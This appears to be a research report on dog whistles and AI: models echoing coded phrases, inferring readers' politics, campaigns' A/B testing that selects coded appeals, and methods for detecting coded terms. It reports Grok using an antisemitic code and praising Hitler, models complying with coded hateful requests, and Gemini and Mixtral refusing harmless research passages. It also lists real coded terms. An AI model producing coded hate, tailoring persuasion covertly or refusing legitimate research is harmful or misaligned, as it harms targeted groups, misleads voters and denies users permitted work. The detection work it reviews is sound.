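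One likely reason models comply with coded requests is that they learn to refuse from examples of openly hateful requests, which coded ones do not closely resemble. But many of the failures probably also required the model to interpret the code correctly to some extent. A model that interpreted "globalist" as a supporter of free trade would write about tariffs. Apparently, a model can interpret a term well enough to continue in the same spirit without the term prompting it to refuse.

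DogBench tests how models respond to coded phrases in the prompt. It does not test whether a model would choose such a phrase on its own, or whether outsiders would miss the second meaning if it did. A harmful reply to a coded request may be openly hateful, and so not double-coded.

There is better evidence that people use AI to make and publish coded material. CyberWell monitors antisemitism online, and its *AI-Generated Antisemitism* examines 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that the organization had confirmed to be antisemitic. Together the posts had over 30 million views. Platforms removed 63.5% of them, leaving about 112. Those were typically implicit, and relied on coded language, humor, stereotypes or disclaimers such as a satire hashtag.

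Some of the people who made these posts may have chosen codes to avoid removal, but the same pattern would appear even if none of them had thought about it, because moderators who delete the explicit posts leave the coded ones behind. Survival also depended on the platform, since TikTok removed 88.2% of the posts found there and X removed only 20%. Every post in the collection was antisemitic, so it cannot be used to estimate how often people ask AI for coded messages in general.

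### When a model repeats a phrase

An LLM learns by predicting the next word in its training text, so it learns which phrases go with which kinds of speaker. McCready's account of dog whistles depends on the same associations. A model that accurately imitated users of the Swedish forum Flashback would write "globalist" far more often than one that imitated users of Familjeliv. It would send insiders the signals they are used to, without any plan to hide anything.

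Models also learn about codes from texts that explain them. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) reports that GPT-3, an early LLM, had some ability to produce dog whistles and explain their covert meanings, though people had to check its answers. The researchers thought this ability probably came from its vast training data. They suggested testing whether a model can learn a covert meaning just from seeing a term used, by controlling whether its training text ever identified the term as a dog whistle.

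The distinction also matters when models write. A model trained on an explanation of a coded phrase could avoid it, or use it skillfully on request, while a model trained only on examples of its use may repeat it because nothing in its training linked the phrase to a warning. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3 and can presumably recognize most published codes, but senders keep replacing those with new ones.

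The best-known public case of repetition involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok commented on a Jewish-sounding surname with the phrase "every damn time." Many readers would take the phrase as annoyance, but antisemites use it under posts about people with Jewish names to suggest that Jews are behind whatever has gone wrong. However, Grok openly explained this second meaning when users asked, and it praised Hitler in other posts.

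xAI apologized four days later. It blamed an update to the software and instructions around Grok, which had been active for 16 hours, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. Among other things, the instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok susceptible to the extremist views in some users' posts.

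This explanation is plausible but incomplete, and xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a short-lived update rather than its main product. An instruction to match a user's tone contains no antisemitic phrases. They must have come from the posts Grok was answering or from its training text, and the model could evidently use them once the instructions changed.

No published study appears to document a model writing a double-coded message when the user did not want one and nothing in the prompt supplied the code. The Grok episode is not such a case, because on xAI's account both the instructions and the users' posts pushed Grok toward what it wrote. The lack of a study is weak evidence that this never happens, since finding a case would take a lot of work. Researchers would have to collect a large amount of ordinary output, search it for phrases that only some readers would recognize, and compare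 it with what people write on the same subjects, because people also use phrases like "inner city" without intending a coded meaning.

### When a model works out who is reading

A model can adapt to a reader only if it knows something about them, and people reveal a good deal without meaning to. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model, could tell Republicans from Democrats by their writing on other subjects.

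The first group was 3,511 members of Debate.org, a debating website, who had stated their party. The second was about 2,000 Reddit users, half from a conservative community and half from a Democratic one, whose comments there had consistently won approval. The researchers inferred the Reddit users' parties from this approval. To check these inferences, they had five people guess the party from samples of the comments. The majority guess matched the inferred party 92% of the time.

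The models' scores are F1 scores averaged over the two parties. For Republicans, F1 combines precision (the share of users the model classifies as Republican who are Republican) with recall (the share of Republicans it correctly identifies). A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

| GPT-4o's task | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a user's party from non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
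| Guess a user's party from political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

On Reddit, GPT-4o's guesses about users were nearly as good without any political posts as with them. Its guesses from single texts were much worse, scoring 0.606 when it had only a user's comments from one non-political community. The improvement came from having the model rate its confidence in each guess, then taking a majority vote among its most confident guesses. A company that stores a long history of someone's conversations could do the same.

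On Debate.org, posts about religion gave a score of 0.742, almost as high as posts about politics, while posts about sports, music, fashion and movies were less informative. The models were more confident when a text contained politically charged words, which included "abortion" and "taxes" but also "Taylor Swift" and "Tesla". The models still performed well after Lee and colleagues removed texts that were filed under nonpolitical subjects but that their classifiers identified as political.

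These users were probably easier to classify than most voters. People who debate politics online, or win approval in a partisan community, tend to have firm views and to talk like others who share them. A campaign cares more about undecided voters. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably guess better.

Wrong guesses hurt a sender whose messages conflict. If a right guess gains 4 points and a wrong one loses 12, the sender needs 75% of its guesses to be right to break even. With two groups of equal size, an F1 score of 0.80 means roughly 80% of guesses are right, which would give an average gain of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.8 points. At the accuracy GPT-4o achieved on Debate.org, the sender would lose about a point on average. Ordinary tailoring is safer, because a tenant who receives an argument meant for homeowners will probably ignore it.

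The researchers did not ask either model to write anything for the users whose party it had inferred, so the results do not show that models adapt their messages to such guesses. If a chatbot did, it could send different persuasive messages to different audiences without a campaign directing it. Two neighbors might ask the same chatbot about the tram line and get incompatible accounts of what the line would do, and neither would have any reason to compare answers.

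### When a campaign keeps whatever works

The remaining route is trial and error, which doesn't require the model or the people using it to have bad intentions or know any coded language. Suppose the dispute over refugee hostels has spread across a whole region, and a candidate for the regional parliament has never heard of the slogan "Roots First."

1. The campaign asks an LLM for 20 versions of an email about community. By chance, one of them mentions "families who have put down roots here."
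2. Software sends each version to 500 people in every district and counts the replies. In the districts where the government planned hostels, ordinary versions get replies from about 4% of people, or 20 out of 500.
3. The "roots" version gets replies from 8% in those districts, or 40 out of 500, because people there remember the slogan.
4. The software keeps the "roots" version for those districts and discards the others.
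5. The campaign asks the LLM for 20 more emails like the winner. Many of them mention roots, and the ones closest to the old slogan do best in the next test.

After a few rounds, the candidate is sending opponents of the hostel an email that they read as a promise. The LLM wrote a pleasant phrase, the software counted replies, and the staff saw only that the email did well.

Luck is unlikely to prevent this, since the best of the 19 ordinary versions would typically get about 28 replies by chance, still far fewer than 40. How the campaign divides its audience matters more, because testing small groups separately allows the code to surface. If the campaign tested the emails on the whole region instead, and only 10% of people knew the slogan, the "roots" version would get replies from about 4.4% of recipients, or 22 out of 500, too few to distinguish it from an ordinary email.

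Whether the winning message is double-coded depends partly on how well the campaign can control who sees each message. The next table gives illustrative changes in support, in percentage points, for an electorate in which 15% of voters oppose the hostel.

| Version | Hostel opponents | Everyone else | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will look after local families" | +1 | +1 | +1.0 |
| "I will block the hostels" | +12 | −4 | −1.6 |
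| "I will look after the families who have put down roots here" | +9 | +1 | +2.2 |

The same procedure can lead to coded or segmented persuasion, depending on whether the campaign can send different people different texts. If it must send everyone the same text, it will end up with the coded version. If it can reach hostel opponents privately, it will do better by sending them the open promise and everyone else something bland, which is segmented persuasion.

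The open promise may never be tested. A candidate who does not intend to block the hostels would not approve it, and if a version were openly hateful, the model might refuse to write it or a platform might remove it. A coded version is more likely to pass these checks, and testing can select only from the versions that remain. The antisemitic posts that CyberWell found still online had been through a similar process.

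There is evidence for only parts of this route. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever Ahead of the 2026 Midterms* (Rahmanan, 2026) cites Josh Bramlett, an advertising researcher at the University of Alabama, who says a campaign can produce dozens of digital variations and test which get the most engagement. The experiments by Tappin and colleagues showed that choosing among finished advertisements by audience can make them more persuasive. But no published study seems to have followed AI-written variants through such tests to see whether coded phrases perform best.

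Campaigns have a practical reason to count clicks and replies instead of votes, since an advertisement's effect on votes is small and hard to measure. Rahmanan also quotes the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who says that experiments find a single political advertisement shifts vote choice by an average of 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points. A simple experiment would need about 61,000 people per version to reliably detect a 0.8-point difference between two versions. Clicks are far more common, but choosing messages by clicks may favor ones that don't persuade. Coppock's research found no correlation between the emotional responses an advertisement produces and how well it changes minds. A code that excites insiders could therefore get the most clicks in every test and still gain the candidate hardly any votes.

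An evaluator who reads only the final email cannot tell whether someone deliberately inserted a phrase to carry a hidden meaning or kept it because it tested well. The discarded versions would help show which happened. If "roots" tested best only in the districts with planned hostels, and the campaign used it only there, then the difference between audiences came from the campaign's own selection, even if it never learned why the phrase worked. How much blame the campaign deserves is a separate question about intent.

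### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI heavily in 2026, mostly in ways that had nothing to do with coded language. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains how this research group, which tracks political advertising, counted the advertisements that used AI. Its staff followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and watched for AI visuals, including deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they did not do. The group's totals grew quickly:

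| Time | AI advertisements identified | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million |

Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending on promoting these advertisements had reached $187 million by the end of the campaign. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the advertisements. Deck adds that spending was more than 3,000 times higher than in the 2024 election cycle, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000. That total may be so low partly because few such advertisements were identified at the time.

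These sums are still small for American politics. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) puts total spending on campaign advertising at more than $10 billion, so AI advertisements accounted for less than 2% of it. The true share is higher, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. In September, 69% of the advertisements on the Wesleyan list had no disclaimer.

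An AI-made advertisement is not necessarily double-coded. In one of the best-known examples, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis to include six genders. Paxton's supporters and Talarico's may react differently, but both can see that the campaign is accusing Talarico of being out of touch with Christian voters. A notice late in the video discloses the use of AI. An evaluator might well object to the ad because the scene is fake, but it has no hidden second message.

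The Wesleyan count also provides little evidence about AI-written text, because its staff looked for AI mainly in what viewers could see on television and online. If a campaign used an LLM to write a thousand different emails, or the script for a video with human actors, the count would probably not include them.

The advertisements also seem unlikely to have moved many votes. Coppock's estimate of 0.7 or 0.8 points comes from political advertisements in general, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI ones to have a much larger effect. Rahmanan suggests that they may instead attract donations, reinforce supporters' existing views or get a candidate noticed. In late October, Dale Leal reported that their electoral effect was still unknown.

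AI text conversations are a more likely source of segmented persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns use LLMs to text with voters. The campaigns give the model approved material and instructions for engaging people. It can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, adopted the technology despite being "personally pretty against AI," because it offered another way to make people feel the campaign was listening to them.

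Approved material limits what a model is likely to say, but the model can still use different arguments with different voters. If a campaign approves ten arguments for the tram, its chatbot can tell tenants about rents and never mention house prices. The chat records would also help the campaign target later messages more narrowly, since a voter's complaint about rent is better information than any guess based on posts about music. Pazzanese (2026), in *You like Ike*, reports that strategists predict AI will bring "seismic shifts" to American political life.

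A television advertisement is public, so journalists and opponents can find it and compare it with others. A voter's text conversation with a campaign's chatbot is normally stored only on the voter's phone and in the records of the campaign and its suppliers. To compare the messages the chatbot sent to homeowners with those it sent to tenants, outsiders would need to get copies from volunteers in both groups or pose as voters.

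## Finding coded terms with word lists and language models

An evaluator who has only a text can start by searching it for phrases already known to be coded. If a phrase also has innocent uses, a language model can help judge whether it is coded in this text. Finding codes that nobody has listed is hardest. Performance drops sharply across these three tasks because the evaluator has less information for each successive task.

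### Searching for listed terms

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* provides a glossary of 340 English terms, mostly American, with more than 1,000 variant forms. The researchers gathered them from academic work, news coverage and wikis. Each entry gives the coded meaning, the kind of person who uses the term, and a real example with its speaker and date. It also records whether the term belongs to formal politics, like "family values," or to internet slang. The glossary has more than 70 entries each for racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms.

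The researchers belonged to almost none of the groups whose language they collected, and insiders have little reason to explain a code that works. Most terms therefore enter the glossary only after someone has exposed them.

A word search also counts innocent uses. The researchers searched a century of speeches in the US Congress for racial dog whistles and found that they became more common after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. This fits what historians say, but the search counted every mention of "property rights" or "welfare reform," whatever the speaker meant. It also counted every mention of "Willie Horton," even when the speaker was criticizing the advertisement about him. In 1988 the members of Congress who used the name were very conservative on average, but the average soon moved left, probably because most mentions now came from the advertisement's critics.

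### Why toxicity scores miss coded sentences

To find hateful posts, many platforms use software that rates whole sentences. Google's Perspective API scores a text from 0 to 1, estimating how likely a reader is to find it toxic. To test how it handles coded terms, the glossary's researchers took 237 hateful sentences with a gap where a group's name would go. They filled the gaps with ordinary group names, slurs or coded terms, producing 7,665 sentences. On average, the versions with coded terms scored as less toxic than those with ordinary names. So did the versions with slurs, perhaps because Perspective did not recognize some slurs as referring to groups of people.

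A low score for a coded sentence isn't exactly a mistake, because Perspective predicts how readers will react, and most readers would find a tirade against "cosmopolitans" strange rather than hateful. Software trained on typical readers' reactions learns how the out-group interprets coded terms.

These test sentences were also easier than most real ones because everything in them except the group's name was openly hostile. By contrast, when Senator Josh Hawley said in 2019 that it was time to end "the cosmopolitan experiment," some people heard an attack on Jews, but the remark can also be read as an ordinary complaint about elites.

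### Telling coded uses from innocent ones

Language models can explain many coded terms, but early ones needed explicit prompting. When the researchers behind the glossary asked GPT-3 about each term, only 8.5% of its answers included the coded meaning. The figure rose to 54.3% when they defined "dog whistle" in the prompt and asked what the term "secretly" meant.

Detecting a coded term requires judging how it is used, because a word like "soy" usually refers to the bean and only sometimes mocks liberal men as effeminate. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tested whether models could detect a dog whistle in a sentence, identify which words it was, and define it. Of the 100 test sentences, 50 contained a dog whistle, 25 used a listed term innocently, and 25 contained no listed term. For comparison, 62 paid online workers did the same tasks by choosing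 from lists of options.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the workers and two of the four models. "With examples" means the prompt included some solved cases.

| Task | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples | Gemini | Gemini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog whistle? | 66.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 81.0 | 86.7 |
| Which words are it? | 49.0 | 59.8 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 75.5 |
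| What does it mean? | 47.3 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 73.5 |

These models are outdated, and current ones would probably do much better, but the drop from the first row to the last is still a useful warning. A model sometimes answered "yes" correctly and then pointed to a different phrase that was provocative but not coded. An evaluator who records only the yes or no would count this as a success.

The scores are also less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "no" would get 50% on the first task and presumably on the other two. Compared with that baseline, the workers could hardly locate or define the dog whistles, as one would expect with phrases meant for insiders.

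Kruk and colleagues got better results by telling the model the term and its coded meaning, showing it about ten sentences containing the term, and asking which ones used it in the coded sense. They repeated the question several times and kept only the answers that never changed. Up to 96.2% of the uses that GPT-4 labeled as coded were in fact coded. Recall was lower, because the procedure discards every case where the model's answers varied.

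The researchers then applied the method to more than 100,000 passages from Reddit and the Congressional Record that contained a listed term. This produced Silent Signals, a collection of 16,550 coded uses of 298 dog whistles. They checked 400 of these by hand and found that 85.3% were correct, so roughly 2,400 examples in the full collection may be wrong. Some drop in precision from the earlier test was likely, because that test had covered only 13 terms.

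Some of the errors came from the glossary. It lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but some Reddit users apply the word to liberals. If such cases count as correct, precision rises to 89.4%. Most of the remaining errors came from people discussing a code without endorsing it. For example, in 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that the United States might turn "its terrorist campaign into a war against Islam." The word carries the coded association there, but McKinney was objecting to that association.

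Two of the models sometimes did not complete the task. Google's service blocked some of Gemini's answers about words such as "groomers," and Mixtral, a downloadable model, declined to discuss some passages containing "fatherless." An evaluator should count blocked answers and refusals separately, since they are easy to mistake for findings that nothing is wrong.

A more basic limitation is that the method classifies each use of a term as either coded or innocent, when a good double-coded message is both. If a model labels the council candidate's "roots" phrase innocent, that label matches how most residents read the phrase but not how the hostel's opponents read it.

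### Finding terms that are not on any list

The simplest way to look for unlisted codes is to ask a language model for some. When the glossary's researchers tried this with GPT-3, it produced 153 of their 340 terms, including 69.4% of the formal political terms but only 12.9% of the internet ones. This method mostly tests the model's memory of codes that people have already written about.

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) introduces a harder task called FETCH!. A system receives a large collection of posts and 20% of the known dog whistles that appear in them, and has to find the other 80%.

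They score the results with a version of the F-score that gives precision more weight than recall, because a person has to check every suggestion. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, then

F0.5 = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*).

A system with 15% precision and 2% recall would score about 6.5%, while one with 2% precision and 15% recall would score about 2.4%. Both would have the same ordinary F1 score.

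The earlier methods came from research on euphemisms. One uses Word2Vec, which represents each word as a set of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. The method starts from known coded terms and collects the words with the most similar numbers, then the words most similar to those. Other methods delete a known coded term from a sentence and have a language model guess what could fill the gap. Both approaches mostly find ordinary words.

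Sasse and colleagues built a new system called EarShot, which works as follows:

1. A small language model converts every post into a set of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each post that contains a known code, the system finds the post with the most similar numbers. The idea is that people who use one code may express similar thoughts with another.
3. In the "direct" version, an LLM reads these similar posts and lists any dog whistles in them.
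4. In the "predict" version, a hate-speech detector or an LLM first discards posts that seem harmless. Standard software then extracts the most important words from the rest.

The next table gives the best F0.5 scores, in percent.

| Collection | Earlier methods | EarShot |
|---|---|---|
| About 16,000 Reddit posts from Silent Signals, all supposed to contain a dog whistle | 5.91 | 23.29 |
| About 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right | 1.86 | 5.70 |
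| 7 million tweets, of which 1 million contained a listed term | 2.47 | 4.63 |

The paper says the earlier methods scored below 5% on every collection, which is nearly right. It reports that EarShot improved on them by 2 to 20 points, but the gain over the best earlier method on each collection was about 2 to 17 points. The 17-point gain came from the collection in which every post was supposed to contain a code. The researchers call the Twitter collection "realistic," but one in seven of its tweets contained a listed term, so even this collection was probably much easier to search than all of Twitter.

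On the tweets, the best-scoring version of EarShot had a precision of 10% and a recall of 1.47%, which means it found about two of the roughly 140 hidden terms. The direct version with a small Llama model found 60% of them, but less than 1% of its suggestions were on the list, so a reviewer would have to read more than 100 suggestions to find each listed term.

These figures could be too low or too high. A suggestion counts as correct only if it matches the glossary, so a real dog whistle that isn't in the glossary counts as a mistake, and the true precision may be higher. But the glossary has been public since 2023 and may have been in the LLMs' training data. If so, the LLMs reproduced some of the terms from training rather than discovering them. The researchers also used small downloadable models that are now well behind the best ones.

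The terms EarShot missed are more worrying than the scores. It did not find emoji codes or phrases with common innocent uses, such as "Federal Reserve." It also missed recent terms like "jogger," which racists began using for Black people after the 2020 killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. On Gab, the version with a hate-speech filter found mainly open slurs, while the much simpler Word2Vec found subtler terms, including "Baltimore." The filter may explain this, because the Perspective results suggest that hate-speech detectors give coded posts low scores. A system that uses one as a filter would then throw away many of the posts it is meant to find.

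### Learning a group's vocabulary from its posts

Models do better when they can see how a group uses a word. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK* (internet shorthand for "if you know, you know"), collected 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums: Stormfront, a white supremacist site, and Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Doctoral researchers who study these groups reviewed 3,050 candidate words from each forum and judged whether seeing somebody use the word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that person belonged to the group. This test is close to the inference in McCready's persona account, and it can pick out words that have no hateful meaning.

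Seven language models were then tested on recognizing the same words. The best, the largest Llama 3.3 model, had an F1 score of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Part of the difference arose because Incels users coin many words with endings such as "-cel" and "-maxx." Without the most common of these, the score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

The model was much better at defining words when it had examples. It correctly explained 44.7% of Incels terms when given only the term and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term. Its best result on Stormfront terms was 73.5%, probably because that forum uses more acronyms and symbols. For example, posts that use KLASP are unlikely to reveal that it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle," however many the model is given.

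Examples were less useful for deciding whether a word was in-group language. They made models answer "yes" more often, which raised recall but lowered precision. De Kock and colleagues suggest the cause was that the prompt said where the posts came from. A model told that posts come from a white supremacist forum may label ordinary words as in-group language. Examples can also be misleading. For "apache," which is part of a transphobic joke, all ten posts happened to be about actual helicopters.

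The 90.3% figure gives only limited reason for optimism about detecting double-coded messages. An outsider may not know what a word like "looksmaxx" means, but can see that it is unusual and look it up. In the terms of the Australian National University talk, much of this vocabulary is nonsense codes, while a politician who wants deniability needs a sense code, which looks like ordinary language.

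### Describing how codes work

An evaluator could also describe common types of coded language to a model without listing particular terms. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used six types: irony, metaphor, pun, abbreviation, idiom and argot (a group's special vocabulary). It tested this approach on implicit hate speech in Chinese and English with Baichuan2 and versions of Llama 2, both older models.

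Adding the coding types to the prompt gave mixed results and often made the models worse. The researchers also trained a separate classifier on a model's internal representations of labeled posts. The table shows F1 scores for the larger Llama model on two of their three datasets. The last column shows the best score from 21 ways of adding the coding types, so it probably overstates their benefit.

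| Dataset | Prompt without types | Classifier without types | Classifier with types (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCN (Chinese) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| ISHate (English) | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Most of the improvement came from training a classifier. The coding types added 4 or 5 points at best, and in some versions they lowered scores sharply. For example, Baichuan2's score on ISHate fell from 0.55 to 0.14 when the researchers added the names, explanations and examples of all six types at once.

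More information about codes can also cause a model to misclassify harmless posts as hateful. Wei and colleagues list one such error, a Chinese comment in which someone laughed at another user's signature with a common abbreviation similar to "LOL." The model classified it as implicit hate, apparently because it had learned to treat abbreviations as a possible sign of hate.

### When the missing clue is cultural

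Users of some French forums write "Suédois" ("Swedes") to mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a comment that something was no more expensive than "teachers and Swedes." GPT-4o-mini explained the comment as a price comparison and suggested that "Swedes" might refer to the cost of living in Sweden.

The same model recognized "Aldophite Laire," a distorted spelling of "Adolf Hitler." The odd spelling may lead a reader to sound the name out, while "Swedes" looks like an ordinary word. These are only two examples, so they don't establish an error rate. But GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy of any ready-made model on the researchers' general test of French toxicity, at 87%, so a model with a good overall score can still miss local codes.

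The way the researchers labeled their data could hide this kind of failure. They automatically marked a comment as non-toxic if GPT-4o-mini classified it as non-toxic or gave it a low toxicity score. This rule labeled about 90% of the 53,622 comments. A human annotator agreed with the automatic labels in a sample, but an annotator who did not know the code would also agree. Coded comments that GPT-4o-mini misclassified could therefore enter the dataset as examples of harmless speech, and a new model trained on them would learn the same mistake.

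### Hidden complaints in restaurant reviews

In a more recent test, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) studied mostly non-hateful codes in Chinese-language Google Maps reviews. Some customers use these codes to hide complaints from business owners and translation software while keeping them readable to other Chinese speakers. The phrase in the title works because "not tasty," spoken quickly in Mandarin, sounds like the words for "newspaper" and "eat."

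The researchers began with 23 coded reviews from the news or social media, plus a few more they found by reading 5,391 restaurant reviews. They made a dictionary of the coded phrases, searched a much larger collection for reviews containing them, and read the results. When a review also contained an unfamiliar code, they added it to the dictionary and searched again, until no new codes appeared. This is a practical way to extend a word list, but it will tend to miss a code that never appears alongside one already in the dictionary.

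They also used failed translations as a clue. If the English version of a review contained Chinese sounds spelled out in Latin letters, the software had probably failed to translate a term.

The final dataset had 900 coded reviews among 7,744. Five models were then prompted to identify the coded ones, given a definition and some examples.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
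| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The three larger models did fairly well, though they are not the strongest models of late 2026. About 12% of the reviews in this test were coded, compared with 19 of the 5,391 restaurant reviews (0.35%), so the models would raise many more false alarms per real case in ordinary use. The test also makes detection easier because many of its codes look odd to anyone who reads Chinese. Wan and colleagues counted only expressions that disguise their meaning through sound, spelling or symbols, so an ordinary phrase with a second political meaning would fall outside their definition.

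### Moderation systems that disagree

Whether a message gets flagged also depends on which company's software checks it. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems, from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Most of the sentences combined a group's name with a hateful phrase, sometimes followed by a call to harm its members. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average hate score for these sentences ranged from 0.514 with Perspective to 0.943 with Mistral's moderation tool. For attacks on "woke people," the range was 0.417 to 0.943.

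Some of this disagreement may come from differences in scale. One system's 0.6 could mean much the same as another's 0.9, and a platform can choose its own cutoff. The sentences were openly hateful, so the study provides no direct evidence about coded terms. But if systems differ this much when the hostility is explicit, an evaluator should not rely on a single system's score to judge a coded message.

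In a smaller part of the study that is more relevant to double coding, the researchers tested positive sentences that contained slurs, such as a statement that all members of a group are great people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated the slurs as harmful anyway, while the other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. If the systems handled coded terms similarly, those that react to particular words would wrongly flag McKinney's speech, and those that go by sentiment would miss the council candidate's friendly leaflet.

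### From forum posts to campaign emails

Most of these tests used text that people wrote online, and most of the codes were hateful. An LLM writing a campaign email will normally produce polite, fluent prose, without the slang or hostility that often surrounds a code on Gab or Stormfront, so a hate-speech filter would discard the email at the first step. The email also has no posting history. An evaluator who knows which forum a comment came from can infer a good deal about what the writer might mean, but a sentence from an LLM could have come from almost any user.

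Harmless codes are even further from what these systems are built to detect. "Wonder-working power" and Subaru's signals to gay viewers contain nothing toxic, so a toxicity score is unlikely to flag them. The restaurant reviews show that models can find codes that are not hateful, but those codes had strange wording that made them noticeable.

Campaign text may be easier to check for coded terms in one respect, because politicians use many old, well-known phrases. GPT-3 gave the coded meaning in 56.0% of its answers about formal political terms, compared with 29.4% for internet slang. But honest politicians also use these phrases, and so do LLMs that have learned to write like them.

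Some appeals, such as the Horton advertisement and the attack on Washington elites that Bonikowski and Zhang tested, contain no coded term, so a better dictionary would not help detect them.

Every method here would probably miss the candidate's leaflet about families who have "put down roots". The phrase isn't on any list, only a few hundred people know the slogan behind it, and there may be no large collection of their posts to search. A current LLM might well notice the connection if the evaluator also gave it local news reports about the "Roots First" campaign, much as ten forum posts helped Llama define unfamiliar words. But the evaluator would first have to know which local dispute to look up. If the model then suggested that hostel opponents read the sentence as a promise, someone would still need to check with them.

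## Testing whether two audiences read the same text differently

In a reader test, people from different audiences read the same text, and researchers compare what each group understands and how it responds. For the council candidate's leaflet, researchers would ask hostel opponents and other residents what they think the candidate promised.

### How to run a reader test

1. **Choose the audiences.** The suspected in-group is people who campaigned against the hostel, and the out-group is everyone else in town. The evaluator should sort readers by what they know or did, since age or party is a poor substitute. The sorting questions should come days earlier or at the very end, because a question about the hostel just before the leaflet would give the second meaning away.
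2. **Write a plain paraphrase without the suspect phrase.** "I will look after families who have lived here for a long time" makes the same ordinary promise without mentioning roots. An openly worded version, "I will block the refugee hostel," is also useful for comparison.
3. **Randomly assign readers to versions.** This happens separately within each audience, and each reader sees only one version.
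4. **Ask an open question.** "What do you think the candidate is promising, and to whom?" suggests no answer. A list of possible meanings would teach outsiders the code.
5. **Measure attitude.** Readers say how likely they are to vote for the candidate, for example on a five-point scale.
6. **Sort the open answers.** Coders use categories that the evaluator fixed in advance, and do not know which audience or version an answer came from.

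The open question matters because a sentence can have two possible meanings without anyone taking it in the second way. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) separates ambiguity, a property of the message, from misunderstanding, in which a listener arrives at a materially different meaning from the one the speaker intended. A difference is material if it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion, which is close to the condition that the difference must matter to the audience's decision. Double-coding does not quite fit this definition of misunderstanding, though, because outsiders who see only a pleasant remark about families have understood what the candidate wanted them to.

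Steps 4 and 5 are in the right order for codes that insiders recognize. But with a covert appeal like the Horton advertisement, asking readers what the sender meant could make them suspicious and weaken the effect before the evaluator measures it. For covert appeals, a separate group should answer only the attitude question, and the evaluator also needs to measure the relevant attitude, such as racial resentment, well before the test.

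Insiders may also keep a coded meaning secret, so their failure to report one is weaker evidence than an explanation of one. They may feel less threatened if asked what *other* people in the group would take the sentence to mean.

No paraphrase matches the original perfectly. For example, "put down roots" is warmer than "lived here for a long time," and people may like it more for that reason alone. If the warmth affects both audiences equally, comparing their responses removes its effect, but using several paraphrases is safer.

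### Measuring differences in interpretation

Suppose 70% of insiders and 5% of outsiders say the leaflet promises to block the hostel. Jensen-Shannon divergence turns this difference into a single number. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of insiders and outsiders who give each kind of answer, and *M* is the average of the two, then

JSD = H(*M*) − [H(*P*) + H(*Q*)] / 2.

Here H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. It equals the sum of each share times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. The divergence is 0 if both audiences give the same mix of answers and 1 bit if their answers never overlap. If the audiences are equally large, the divergence is also the average information that one reader's answer provides about which audience the reader came from.

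In this example the average share is 37.5%, which has an entropy of 0.954 bits. The entropies for insiders and outsiders are 0.881 and 0.286 bits, which average 0.584, so the divergence is 0.954 − 0.584, or about 0.37 bits.

The other versions give this number some context. These figures are illustrative:

| Version | Insiders who report a promise to block the hostel | Outsiders who report it | Divergence |
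|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 10% | 5% | 0.007 bits |
| "Put down roots" | 70% | 5% | 0.37 bits |
| Openly worded promise | 98% | 97% | Less than 0.001 bits |

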